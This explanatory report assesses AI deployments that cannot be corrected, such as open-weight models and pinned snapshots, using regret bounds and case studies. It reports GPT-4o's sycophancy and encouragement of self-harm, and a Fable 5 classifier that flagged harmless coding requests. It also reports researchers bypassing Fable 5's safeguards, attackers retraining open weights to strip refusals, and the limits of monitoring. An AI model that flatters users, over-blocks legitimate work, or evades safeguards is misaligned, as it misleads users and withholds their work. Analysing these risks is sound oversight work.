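# Open-weight models and pinned model versions: judging AI deployments that cannot be corrected

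## What a low-stakes deployment is, and why it depends on correction

A deployment of an AI model is low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions by the model matters much, so that only its average behaviour over a long period counts. A decision here is one output that a person or system acts on, such as an answer to a customer's question or a single step by an agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software). Paul Christiano, who had earlier run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, defined the low-stakes setting in 2021 for research on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Researchers have since used it to argue that a particular deployment could be acceptably safe even though the model will make some mistakes. This argument works only if someone finds the mistakes and retrains the model to stop making them before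 they add up.

Some deployed models will not be corrected. The developer may have published the model, so that copies run on machines it cannot reach, or a customer may keep using an old version after the developer has moved to a newer one. People still have to decide whether to approve these deployments, and they first need to know what is running and who holds it.

### Weights, snapshots and pinned versions

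A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the smaller of those two models as having about 21 billion weights, stored in a file of 12.8 gibibytes. A file that size fits on an ordinary memory stick.

Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on servers controlled by its developer or a cloud provider and is reached over a network. For example, when OpenAI updated its model GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, people who used it in ChatGPT had nothing to install. Businesses that build their own software on a hosted model can also choose to get updates automatically. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a model name, chat-latest, that always points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI regularly changes which model the name points to, most recently in November 2026, and recommends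 a named model family for production use instead.

A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a hosted model. OpenAI, for example, has listed gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 beside the general name gpt-4o. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* states that Claude versions with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. A customer who picks a snapshot and stays with it has a pinned version. Suppose an insurer builds a tool that reads incoming letters and sends each to the right department. Its engineers test the tool on one snapshot for a month, find it good enough, and leave it alone. They have followed the advice in Anthropic's *Models overview*, which recommended specific versions in production for consistent behaviour, because a general name would move to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release.

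A customer can also pin a version without meaning to. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 points to the latest version. From the 4.6 generation on, an undated name refers to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic does not update that snapshot's weights or configuration, and releases any improved version under a new name. The earlier name claude-sonnet-4-5 looks very similar, but it does move to the most recent dated snapshot. An engineer who types one of these names into a program and forgets about it may therefore have a model that changes or one that never will, and she can't tell which from the name alone.

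A pinned version lasts at most until its retirement, when the provider stops serving it. The provider may give fairly long notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that in June 2026 the company told users of some older image models that it would remove them in December. OpenAI's developer catalogue, *Models*, still listed GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in August 2026, though they were several generations behind the model it then recommended.

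An open-weight model has no such date. Anyone may download its weights, whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a dental practice could keep it on an office laptop to draft letters to patients, without a network connection or an OpenAI account. OpenAI says that once the weights are out, attackers could train the model further to get round its refusals or to do harm, and OpenAI could neither add new protections nor revoke access. It adds that businesses may have to build their own safeguards to match those around its hosted models. These service guardrails, meaning the filters and monitoring around a hosted model, run on the provider's servers and don't come with the downloaded weights.

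According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, and nobody can roll back all the copies. The report also puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, so this problem affects very capable systems too.

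Open weights and pinning also have benefits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) credits open weights with outside scrutiny of powerful models, easier research (including safety research), wider adoption, and a spread of power beyond a few rich countries and laboratories. The extent of these benefits depends on what else the developer shares, such as data and documentation. Pinning prevents updates from introducing new faults, but it also blocks corrections, which the low-stakes argument depends on.

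### Christiano's definition

Christiano considered an AI system that makes T decisions, one after another. At step t, the system receives an input, x[t], and produces an output, y[t]. At the insurer, each x[t] is a letter and each y[t] is the department the model sends it to.

The stakes per decision, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), are the largest possible difference in value between the best and worst outputs for any single decision, assuming that an aligned model makes every later decision. Because of this assumption, ρ includes all of a decision's own lasting consequences but none of the harm from later mistakes. An agent that deletes the only copy of a customer's file has made a high-stakes decision, however quickly it did so.

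The latency, k, is the delay, measured in decisions, before the model learns from what has happened. In Christiano's definition, the developer can train the model on all the data up to decision t before the model has to make decision t+k. A week's delay therefore means a far larger k for a copy that sorts 2,000 letters a day than for one that sorts ten.

Regret is the value lost compared with an aligned model making the same decisions. The goal in the low-stakes setting is to keep total regret within O(ρk√T), where O means "up to some constant factor". Because this limit grows with the square root of the number of decisions, T, the permitted average loss per decision becomes very small over a long enough deployment. If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, the permitted regret grows only tenfold, so the permitted average loss falls to a tenth of what it was.

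Christiano described ρk as the total damage that machine-learning systems can do before retraining. If a misdirected letter costs the insurer at most $20, and we generously assume that the developer retrains the model every night on that day's errors, a fault that appears in the morning can affect at most about 2,000 letters before a corrected model takes over. Even if the model got every letter wrong in the costliest way, the loss would be 2,000 times $20, or $40,000. The bound is useful only when that product is small compared with the total value at stake.

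The argument for the bound starts with an imaginary history in which an aligned model makes all T decisions. The real model's decisions then replace the aligned model's one at a time, beginning with the first. Replacing decision t lowers the expected value by U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), where y\*[t] is the aligned model's output and U[t](y) is the expected value if the system outputs y at step t and is aligned from then on. After the last replacement, the history is the real one, so the total regret is the sum of these T differences. Each difference is at most ρ, and they shrink as the model learns.

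For online learning, meaning training that continues while the system is in use, mathematicians can prove that the sum grows no faster than √T if the loss function is convex. The loss function is the score that training drives down, and a convex one is shaped like a bowl, with no false bottoms to get stuck in. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Christiano acknowledged this and offered a heuristic argument instead of a proof. He argued that when training fails to find the best solution, it holds back the aligned model too, so the gap between the trained model and the aligned one should behave much as the theory predicts. He also worked through only the case k = 1 and assumed that larger values were basically the same. The bound is therefore a reasonable target for real language models, but it has not been proved for them.

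It also assumes a perfect training objective, one that scores every output at its true value. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption. It outlines a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe in a given setting, and uses Christiano's definition. If training leaves the system wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The added term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so its average per decision stays constant however long the system runs. With stakes of $20 and one error in a thousand, that average is two cents, which is tolerable for letters and many other uses.

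### Why unfamiliar inputs stop being a worry

Developers ordinarily have to worry about distributional shift, where a model meets inputs unlike anything in its training data. A model can perform well in every test and then fail when the world changes, and nobody can list all the changes in advance. In the low-stakes setting this problem largely goes away, because the developer keeps training the model on whatever actually arises. Suppose the insurer starts selling cover for pets. At first the model sends letters about sick dogs to the motor department, but those errors go into the next round of training and the model adapts. Each error did little harm and the bad spell was short, so nobody had to foresee the new kind of letter. As Christiano put it in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan later in 2021, the system can do bad things for a while, but eventually its developers fold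 that data back into training.

The remaining worry is the objective, because retraining removes only the errors that a person or an automatic score recognises. Christiano therefore did not think that low stakes made AI harmless. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and pointed out that things could still go badly wrong if people could not understand the pieces. He also required that AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from the people in charge of it, since otherwise no one would be left to correct the systems.

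He offered this as a subproblem that researchers could make progress on. Finding a good objective for low-stakes decisions would solve a real part of alignment, and researchers could work on catastrophes afterwards. He did not claim that real deployments meet the low-stakes condition, and told Filan that they almost certainly could fail to. A single bad decision could do so much harm that a guarantee about average performance would not be enough. His example was a system that works well except in one decision out of every quadrillion, when it decides to start killing people.

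He liked the low-stakes assumption partly because it concerns the environment in which a system works and assumes nothing about the system's inner workings. This is also useful outside research, because an assessor can examine the assumption without settling what a model "really" wants. It also means that whether the stakes are low always depends on where a model is used. The same weights may be low-stakes in the insurer's post room but not in a hospital pharmacy.

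### Two ways to fail

Since the condition is that ρk stay small, it fails when either factor is large.

A large ρ means that a single decision can be disastrous. An agent with authority to move a pension fund's money, or to change the settings of a chemical plant, may do its greatest damage on the first day. Fast retraining can't prevent that damage because it comes afterwards. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such settings, and their own example shows how much work it can take to keep ρ low. They imagine an AI research agent in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper, which goes through further checks before anyone uses it. The developers then reset the whole data centre.

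In the same hypothetical data centre, a judging process scores everything the agent does, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps. If k is large, small errors run on for too long. This is the easier failure to overlook, since each decision may look trivial. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the updates come often enough and that developers can effectively update every copy of the model. Open-weight models and pinned versions make it doubtful that either requirement can be met.

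If the insurer keeps its pinned snapshot for two years of 250 working days each, the model will sort a million letters without learning from any of them. The ceiling on the damage before correction rises from $40,000 to $20 million, though the real loss would surely be much smaller. The ceiling is higher only because k is larger, and no single letter matters more than before. The provider may have fixed the fault long ago in a newer snapshot, but the insurer won't benefit until somebody there switches to it. The dental practice is worse off in one respect, because its letters never leave the laptop and OpenAI has no way of learning that the model gets them wrong. If OpenAI did publish a better version, somebody at the practice would have to hear of it and install it.

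The latency k can be large even for a hosted model that updates automatically, because an update corrects a fault only if the developer knew of it and trained against it. Latency can also differ between copies of the same open-weight release, since one operator may replace a faulty model within a day while another runs it for years. As k approaches the whole life of the deployment, Christiano's bound no longer guarantees anything.

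### What an assessor has to find out

Anyone approving or assessing this kind of deployment has to answer a series of questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Who can still correct each deployed copy, and who would have to act for a correction to reach it?
2. How much harm could the model's errors add up to if no correction comes?
3. How long will people go on using this version, and for how many decisions?
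4. What might the model become after release, once other people have trained it further or removed its safeguards, and how can one test for that beforehand?
5. In view of all this, should the developer publish the weights, and if so, at once or in stages?
6. If a customer pins a version, on what date must its use end?
7. When a fault appears in copies that nobody can recall, who should do what?

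## Finding out who can still correct a deployed copy

An assessment starts with a list of every place where the model runs. Each copy needs its own entry, because a company may run one model in several ways and a different person may be in charge of each copy. Suppose the managers of the insurer with the letter-sorting tool ask what AI the company uses, expecting to hear about the sorter. They learn that staff also ask a chat assistant on the web about policy wording. The fraud team has downloaded an open-weight model to a workstation to keep claimants' medical records in the building. The telephone system came with a model that its supplier had trained further on recorded calls. Nobody had thought to mention the last two because neither appears on a bill from an AI company.

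For each copy, the assessor asks who can correct it, how long a correction takes to reach it, and whether anyone can refuse the correction. A correction can be retraining, replacement, filtering or shutdown. The answers depend mostly on the kind of deployment.

| Deployment | Who can change it | How fast | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that updates automatically | The host, which is often also the developer | Hours to days | Nobody, short of leaving the service |
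| Pinned hosted snapshot | The customer, by moving to another version; the host, by adding filters or switching the snapshot off | As long as the customer takes to test a replacement; hours if the host switches it off | The customer can decline newer versions until retirement, but cannot refuse a shutdown |
| Closed model installed on a customer's premises or on a disconnected government network | The customer, by installing what the developer supplies or by switching the model off | As long as the customer takes to approve and install a new version | The customer |
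| Open weights served by a third-party host | The host; the developer can only offer a new version | Hours to days if the host acts | The host can ignore the developer's fix; the customer can take the same weights elsewhere |
| Open weights on private machines | Whoever runs the machine | From minutes to never | Whoever runs the machine |
| Derivatives (models that others make from published weights) | Whoever made the derivative, then whoever runs each copy | The delays of everyone in the chain, added together | Anyone in the chain |

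These times start when someone who can act learns of the fault. The latency, k, also includes every decision the model makes before then, and those decisions can make up most of it.

### GPT-4o and gpt-oss

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas and agreed with people when it should have objected, a fault researchers call sycophancy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that outside evaluation found excessive sycophancy and encouragement of self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

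The update had reached users by 25 April. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions that a host places ahead of every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. It began restoring the earlier version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later attributed the flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Reversing the update required no training because OpenAI still had the old weights and could serve them again.

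Providers will probably seldom correct a widely used model much better than that, and that correction still took about four days. A model sorting 2,000 letters a day would have handled some 8,000 in that time, most of them before the restoration began. An assessor who hears that a provider can replace a model "within a day" should therefore also ask how long the provider would take to notice that the model needed replacing.

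ChatGPT users could not refuse the faulty update or its reversal. A business that had pinned gpt-4o-2024-11-20 would have kept its old model throughout and would not have needed the reversal.

Casper and colleagues contrast this episode with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, whose release they describe as "not reversible". They do not claim that it shares GPT-4o's fault. But if somebody found the same fault in it, OpenAI could only publish better weights and stop distributing the old ones. Casper and colleagues accept that stopping distribution can make a model much harder to get, but the copies already on people's machines would go on flattering their users.

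When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, more than three million times a month. This figure is a poor guide to how many copies are in use. A company may download the same file every time it starts a new server, and a student may download it once and never open it. People also copy the model from one machine to another without using the website. This uncertainty matters to an assessor because OpenAI could not contact everyone who runs the model, even with an urgent warning.

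### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A host can also stop a model outright. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shared an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, but had much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

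The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

The shutdown took a few hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order. That is one person's log, but Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also reports that users lost access by about 10 p.m. If the insurer's sorter handles its 2,000 letters over an eight-hour day, it would sort almost 1,200 in that time.

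Anthropic could refuse until the order came. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Fable 5 was still running when the written order arrived more than four hours later. An assessor listing who can correct a hosted model should therefore include any authority that can compel the host, and should distinguish a request from an order.

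Customers had no say. 9to5Mac reported that requests to Fable 5 on Anthropic's developer platform returned an error, while new sessions in Anthropic's own products ran on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less powerful model. So people chatting with Claude got a substitute automatically, but a company whose software called Fable 5 by name had to change the software or go without.

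Access returned on 1 July, about 18 days after the shutdown. The government had allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and it lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Customers using Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there separately. This is one reason to list each route to a hosted model on its own line.

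It is debatable whether there was much of a fault to correct. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had produced code to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had seen Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report. But a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. Either way, the episode shows that whoever can remove a bad version of a hosted model at short notice can also remove a good one, leaving the people who depend on it to get their work done another way.

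It is less clear whether the US government could use the same legal route again. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had consistently held that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada went to court to overturn the order. But this dispute is about legal authority. Anthropic clearly has the technical ability to turn the model off within an evening, and no company has that ability over gpt-oss-120b.

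### "Cannot" and "has agreed not to"

A developer can still correct a pinned snapshot that it hosts, but not a copy of the weights that someone has downloaded. OpenAI cannot correct the copy of gpt-oss on the dental practice's laptop. The insurer's pinned snapshot runs on the provider's own servers, so the provider could replace it at any time. It has agreed not to, because customers like the insurer want the model they tested.

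An agreement of this kind lasts only as long as the host is willing and legally able to keep it. If the name claude-fable-5 referred to one fixed snapshot, as Anthropic's other recent names do, then every business whose software used that name had a pinned version, and they all lost it on the same evening. Providers also routinely retire snapshots and switch them off. So any pinned snapshot can still be corrected, although the correction may be a shutdown that the customer didn't want.

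A host can also correct a snapshot without changing its weights. Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. By Anthropic's account, the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model. The service may therefore start behaving differently for a customer who has pinned a version, even though the weights are the same. An assessor should ask whether the provider's promise covers the guardrails as well as the weights, and whether the customer wants it to.

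Open weights on a private machine can also be corrected, because whoever holds them has more control over the model than any customer of a hosted one. The insurer's fraud team could retrain its copy on the cases the model got wrong, put a filter in front of it, replace it with a better model or delete it. The team doesn't need the developer's permission to do any of this, and it can ignore the developer's advice.

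In practice that power may be of little use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. It treats this as an obstacle to criminals, but it equally hinders honest people trying to repair a model. The dental practice's model is much smaller, but nobody there knows how to retrain it, and the receptionist who uses it probably wouldn't recognise a subtle fault. For such a copy, the realistic question is whether anyone able to act on a fault would ever hear about it.

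The distinction also changes what an assessor can ask for. If the developer has agreed not to correct a copy, the customer can try to renegotiate. The insurer, for example, might ask its provider to warn it of known faults in the snapshot, or agree in advance that the provider may add an emergency filter. No such agreement is possible when the developer cannot correct the copy, so the assessor has to look at the holder's own arrangements.

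### Closed models that the developer cannot reach

Some customers run a closed model on systems that its developer cannot access. The best public evidence about such deployments comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national-security users, since March 2025. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using the models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, partly on the theory that Anthropic could interfere with models the military was already using.

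Anthropic argued in an April filing to an appeals court that it had no visibility, no technical ability and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, said the claim covered Claude on classified military networks.

Anthropic had an obvious reason to deny the accusation, so its statement alone would be weak evidence. But the government had strong reason to contradict the statement and did not. S&P Global reported that at a hearing in a parallel case in California, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter Claude on government systems. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model there without the department's consent, though it said that an audit was under way. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District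 Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She wrote in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the company "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to its technology once it is in a national-security system.

Lin's order also shows how little Anthropic can see of Claude Gov's use. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The restrictions on use are contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. Suppose Claude Gov regularly misread dates in one foreign language. Anthropic would learn of it only if an official reported it, and secrecy might prevent the official from sharing the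 documents that showed the error.

The order describes an easier case from 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The court record contains no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

A classified copy can still be corrected if the customer wants it to be. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one of Anthropic's lawyers told the appeals court that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. With permission, it could presumably supply a new version for the military to install. The military can therefore refuse changes it doesn't want, but a known fault can also stay in service while officials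 review the replacement.

Bloomberg Government also reported the opposing worry, that the software might contain restrictions the government did not know about. This worry remains even if Anthropic has no access after delivery, since a developer shapes a model's behaviour before handing it over. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. On a network the developer can't see into, those tests have to catch much of what monitoring would catch elsewhere.

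These details concern one developer and one unusually secretive customer, so other deployments may differ. Another company's closed model, running on a hospital's own servers, might download updates every night. An assessor should get the supplier's written answer about who can still correct the copy, and have a network engineer check whether the machine connects to any outside network.

### Third-party hosts and derivatives

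Open weights often run on the servers of a company that did not develop them. To the customer, this looks much like any other hosted model, and the host can filter, replace or withdraw it just as quickly. But the developer can only publish a better version and hope that the host adopts it. An assessor therefore needs to know which version the host is serving, whether the host follows the developer's announcements, and whether it tells customers when it changes something.

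If such a host withdraws a faulty model, its customers can keep using it by downloading the same weights or finding another host that still offers them. Fable 5's customers had neither option. An assessor therefore needs to know where the host's customers went before concluding that the withdrawal ended their use of the model.

Derivatives are harder still to correct because several people may have to act in turn. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several countries, which makes it hard to settle who is accountable for harm. The chain for the insurer's telephone model is short, but if the original developer publishes a fix, the supplier still has to repeat its own training on the corrected weights, test the result and send it to the insurer, which then has to install it. If the supplier takes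 six weeks and the insurer two, a system that handles 500 calls each working day will take another 20,000 calls before the fix is in place.

The supplier could also accidentally undo the fix. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. If the supplier's training caused the fault, the original developer will have nothing to fix. The insurer should ask what would happen if the supplier went out of business, since it might be left with a model that none of its staff know how to retrain.

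### Checking the answers

Most people who answer these questions will never have had to correct a model, so they may be too optimistic. It helps to ask when somebody last made such a change and how long it took. If nobody ever has, a rehearsal takes little effort. The fraud team could replace its model with a different one on an ordinary workday while a colleague times it. The team may discover that only the person who installed the original had the password, and that this person has since left.

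The assessor should also ask who would hear about a fault. The insurer's provider might email a warning about the pinned snapshot, but that helps little if the email goes to the engineer who opened the account and has since changed jobs. The fraud team may get no message about its model, so someone has to be responsible for checking the developer's page.

The last step is to turn each delay into a number of decisions. If the insurer would need two working weeks to notice a fault in the sorter and another three to test and install a newer snapshot, k is 25 working days at 2,000 letters a day, or 50,000. If nobody can name the person who would make the change, the assessor should assume that no correction will come and set k to the number of decisions the copy has left to make.

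## Calculating the harm when no correction is coming

If k is the number of decisions a copy has left, then k equals T, the number of decisions in the whole deployment. Christiano's goal was to keep regret within ρk√T, up to a constant factor, which becomes ρT√T when k = T. That can't be a useful limit, because T decisions that lose at most ρ each cannot lose more than ρT in total. For the insurer's million letters over two years, ρT is $20 million, but ρT√T is $20 billion.

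The expression stops being useful even when corrections still arrive, if they are delayed too long. It exceeds ρT whenever k is larger than √T, and for the insurer √T is only 1,000 letters, or half a day's post. So even if the developer retrained the model every night, the expression would put no useful limit on the insurer's losses over two years. Christiano was describing a research goal and had little need for precision about longer delays, but an assessor does. Mathematicians have worked out a better expression.

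### Regret when feedback arrives late

The √T in Christiano's goal comes from online convex optimisation, the study of online learning with convex loss functions. Researchers in this field have long had practical reasons to study late feedback. For example, a website that shows advertisements has to keep choosing new ones before it has data on whether anyone clicked on the last few.

One solution is to run k separate learners in rotation. If k is 3, the first learner makes decisions 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second starts at decision 2, and the third starts at decision 3. The feedback on a learner's previous decision arrives before its next turn, so each learner can operate as if there were no delay. Each makes T/k decisions and therefore has regret of order ρ√(T/k). The total across all k learners is of order k × ρ√(T/k), which is ρ√(kT).

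Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, credit this construction to a 2002 paper by Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich, and extend it to delays that vary. Langford, Smola and Zinkevich (2009), in *Slow Learners are Fast*, had reached a guarantee of the same order with a single learner that applies each update late. That guarantee holds only if T is at least the square of the delay, so it doesn't cover a model that nobody ever corrects.

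Langford and colleagues also describe a worst case, in which an adversary sends the learner a batch of identical cases that lasts as long as the delay, and then a batch of different ones. The learner cannot react to the first case in a batch until the batch is over, so it repeats the same mistake throughout. If the delay lasts for the whole deployment, there is only one batch, and the regret is T times the loss on a single decision. No learning method can avoid this, because the learner gets no feedback during the deployment. The expression ρ√(kT) also becomes ρT when k = T.

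For the insurer, with ρ = $20 and T = 1 million, the expressions give these limits, leaving out constant factors:

| Latency k | Christiano's ρk√T | Delayed feedback, ρ√(kT) | Ceiling, ρT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20 million |
| 2,000 letters (retraining every night) | $40 million | $0.9 million | $20 million |
| 50,000 letters (five working weeks) | $1 billion | $4.5 million | $20 million |
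| 1 million letters (no correction) | $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million |

More recent work barely changes the last row. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) puts the best known bound for general convex losses at roughly √(T + D), where D is the sum of all the delays. The paper counts a delay only up to the end of the deployment, because later feedback cannot affect any decision. A correction that comes too late is therefore equivalent to one that never comes, and k never needs to be larger than T. If no feedback arrives at all, D is T(T − 1)/2 and the bound is about 0.7T. For some loss functions with a more favourable shape, regret grows only with the logarithm of T when feedback is prompt, but without feedback the paper's bound for them also grows in proportion to T.

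Joulani and colleagues found that delay costs much less if cases keep arriving in the same random mix than if someone chooses them to cause trouble. If the insurer's letters arrive in a steady random mix, delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, so a latency of 50,000 letters would cost something like $1 million instead of $4.5 million. But the added amount is roughly ρk. If no correction comes, k = T and that amount is $20 million again, so the steady mix doesn't lower the ceiling.

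These results rest on assumptions that a real language model may not meet. Langford and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues assume convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Joulani and colleagues assume a learner with a proven limit on its regret when feedback is prompt. For the steady mix, they also assume a finite set of possible decisions and independent cases. The ceiling is simple multiplication, so it holds for any model. For a copy that nobody will correct, an assessor can therefore be sure only of the ceiling, which is the largest of these limits and grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

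### From the ceiling to an expected loss

The insurer would lose $20 million only if every letter went to the worst possible department. To estimate a more realistic loss, an assessor can use this formula:

**expected harm = error rate × mean cost of an error × total remaining decisions**

If the sorter misdirects one letter in a thousand and the average mistake costs $5, a million letters produce 1,000 mistakes and $5,000 of harm, which is 1/4,000 of the ceiling. The total grows in proportion to use, but a good model causes very little harm per use.

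The error rate should come from tests that resemble real use. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, points out that safety tests typically run each prompt one to three times, often with the model's randomness turned off. A model that usually refuses a dangerous request but occasionally complies can pass such a test. When Broadwater ran the same prompts many times, models with similar scores on the usual tests failed at substantially different rates. Broadwater also warns that a model's repeated answers may be correlated. This doesn't change the expected number of errors, because averages add up whether or not events are independent, but it makes the actual number harder to predict.

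The cost of a mistake has to be the mean, which may be far from the typical cost. If 999 mistakes cost $1 each and one costs $100,000, the mean is about $101. An assessor who asked staff what a mistake "usually" costs would underestimate the harm about a hundredfold.

The total number of remaining decisions is the area under a graph of decisions per day over time. If use starts at u decisions a day and halves every h days, the total up to day D is (u × h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−D/h)), where ln 2 is about 0.69.

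In an invented example, a developer publishes the weights of a model that people use for 100 million decisions a day. Use halves every 180 days. One decision in a million is an error, and each error costs $100, so the harm on the first day is $10,000. Since the half-life h is 180 days, h / ln 2 is about 260 days, so total future use equals about 260 days of use at the starting rate.

| What happens | Decisions before it ends | Expected harm |
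|---|---|---|
| A correction reaches every copy after 30 days | 2.8 billion | $0.28 million |
| Everyone stops using the model after a year | 19.6 billion | $1.96 million |
| No correction | 26 billion | $2.6 million |
| No correction, and use stays constant for ten years | 365 billion | $36.5 million |

The 30-day correction prevents almost nine-tenths of the harm. Retirement after a year prevents only a quarter, because by then people have made three-quarters of the decisions they would make with the model. The total also depends heavily on the forecast of use. The model is equally accurate in the last two rows of the table, but the harm is 14 times greater in the bottom one. Halving the error rate could take a developer months and would change the total by less than this difference in use.

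Whether $2.6 million in harm is too much depends on what people gain from the model. The harm works out to a hundredth of a cent per decision. If each decision were worth one cent to the person who used it, the benefits would come to $260 million, a hundred times the harm. So it can be reasonable to approve a model that nobody will correct. But the people harmed by the errors may not be the people who benefit, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

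### When the total has no limit

In the invented example, the harm stays below $2.6 million however long people keep using the model, because each 180-day period contains half as many decisions as the one before. The first has 13 billion, the next 6.5 billion, and so on, so the total stays below 26 billion.

A slower decline can remove this limit. Suppose use again falls to half its initial level after 180 days, but then to a third after 360 days and a quarter after 540. In the long run, daily use falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since release. The first 180 days contain about 12.5 billion decisions, as do the next 360 days and the 720 days after that. Each period is twice as long as the last and adds the same number of decisions, so the total grows without limit.

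These two kinds of decline can be hard to tell apart at first. After one year, the total is 19.6 billion decisions if use keeps halving and 19.9 billion if it follows the slower curve. After ten years, the totals are 26 billion and 55 billion. Someone with good records could see the difference earlier, since daily use at the end of the first year would be 25 million decisions if use keeps halving and 33 million on the slower curve. But nobody has complete records for weights that people run on their own machines.

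If the assessor can't rule out the slower decline, the total harm with no correction may have no definite value, so it's better to give the harm over a chosen period. On the slower curve, the same errors would cost about $5.5 million over ten years and $9.6 million over a century. Most of this harm comes late, when few people are likely to be watching the model.

### A disaster too rare for tests to exclude

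Now suppose the same invented model has another fault, which causes a disaster in one out of every 100 billion decisions, on average. If p is the probability of a disaster per decision and N is the number of decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is very close to 1 − e^(−pN) when p is tiny.

The chance is about 3% over the 30 days before a correction, and about 23% with no correction. If use stays constant for ten years, it is 97%.

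*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a more general version of this formula, in which each request has its own probability of producing the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues observe that the risk often comes from a small number of requests. For rare events, this unevenness barely changes the overall chance, provided the average probability is right. But it makes testing harder, because a sample can easily miss the few high-risk requests.

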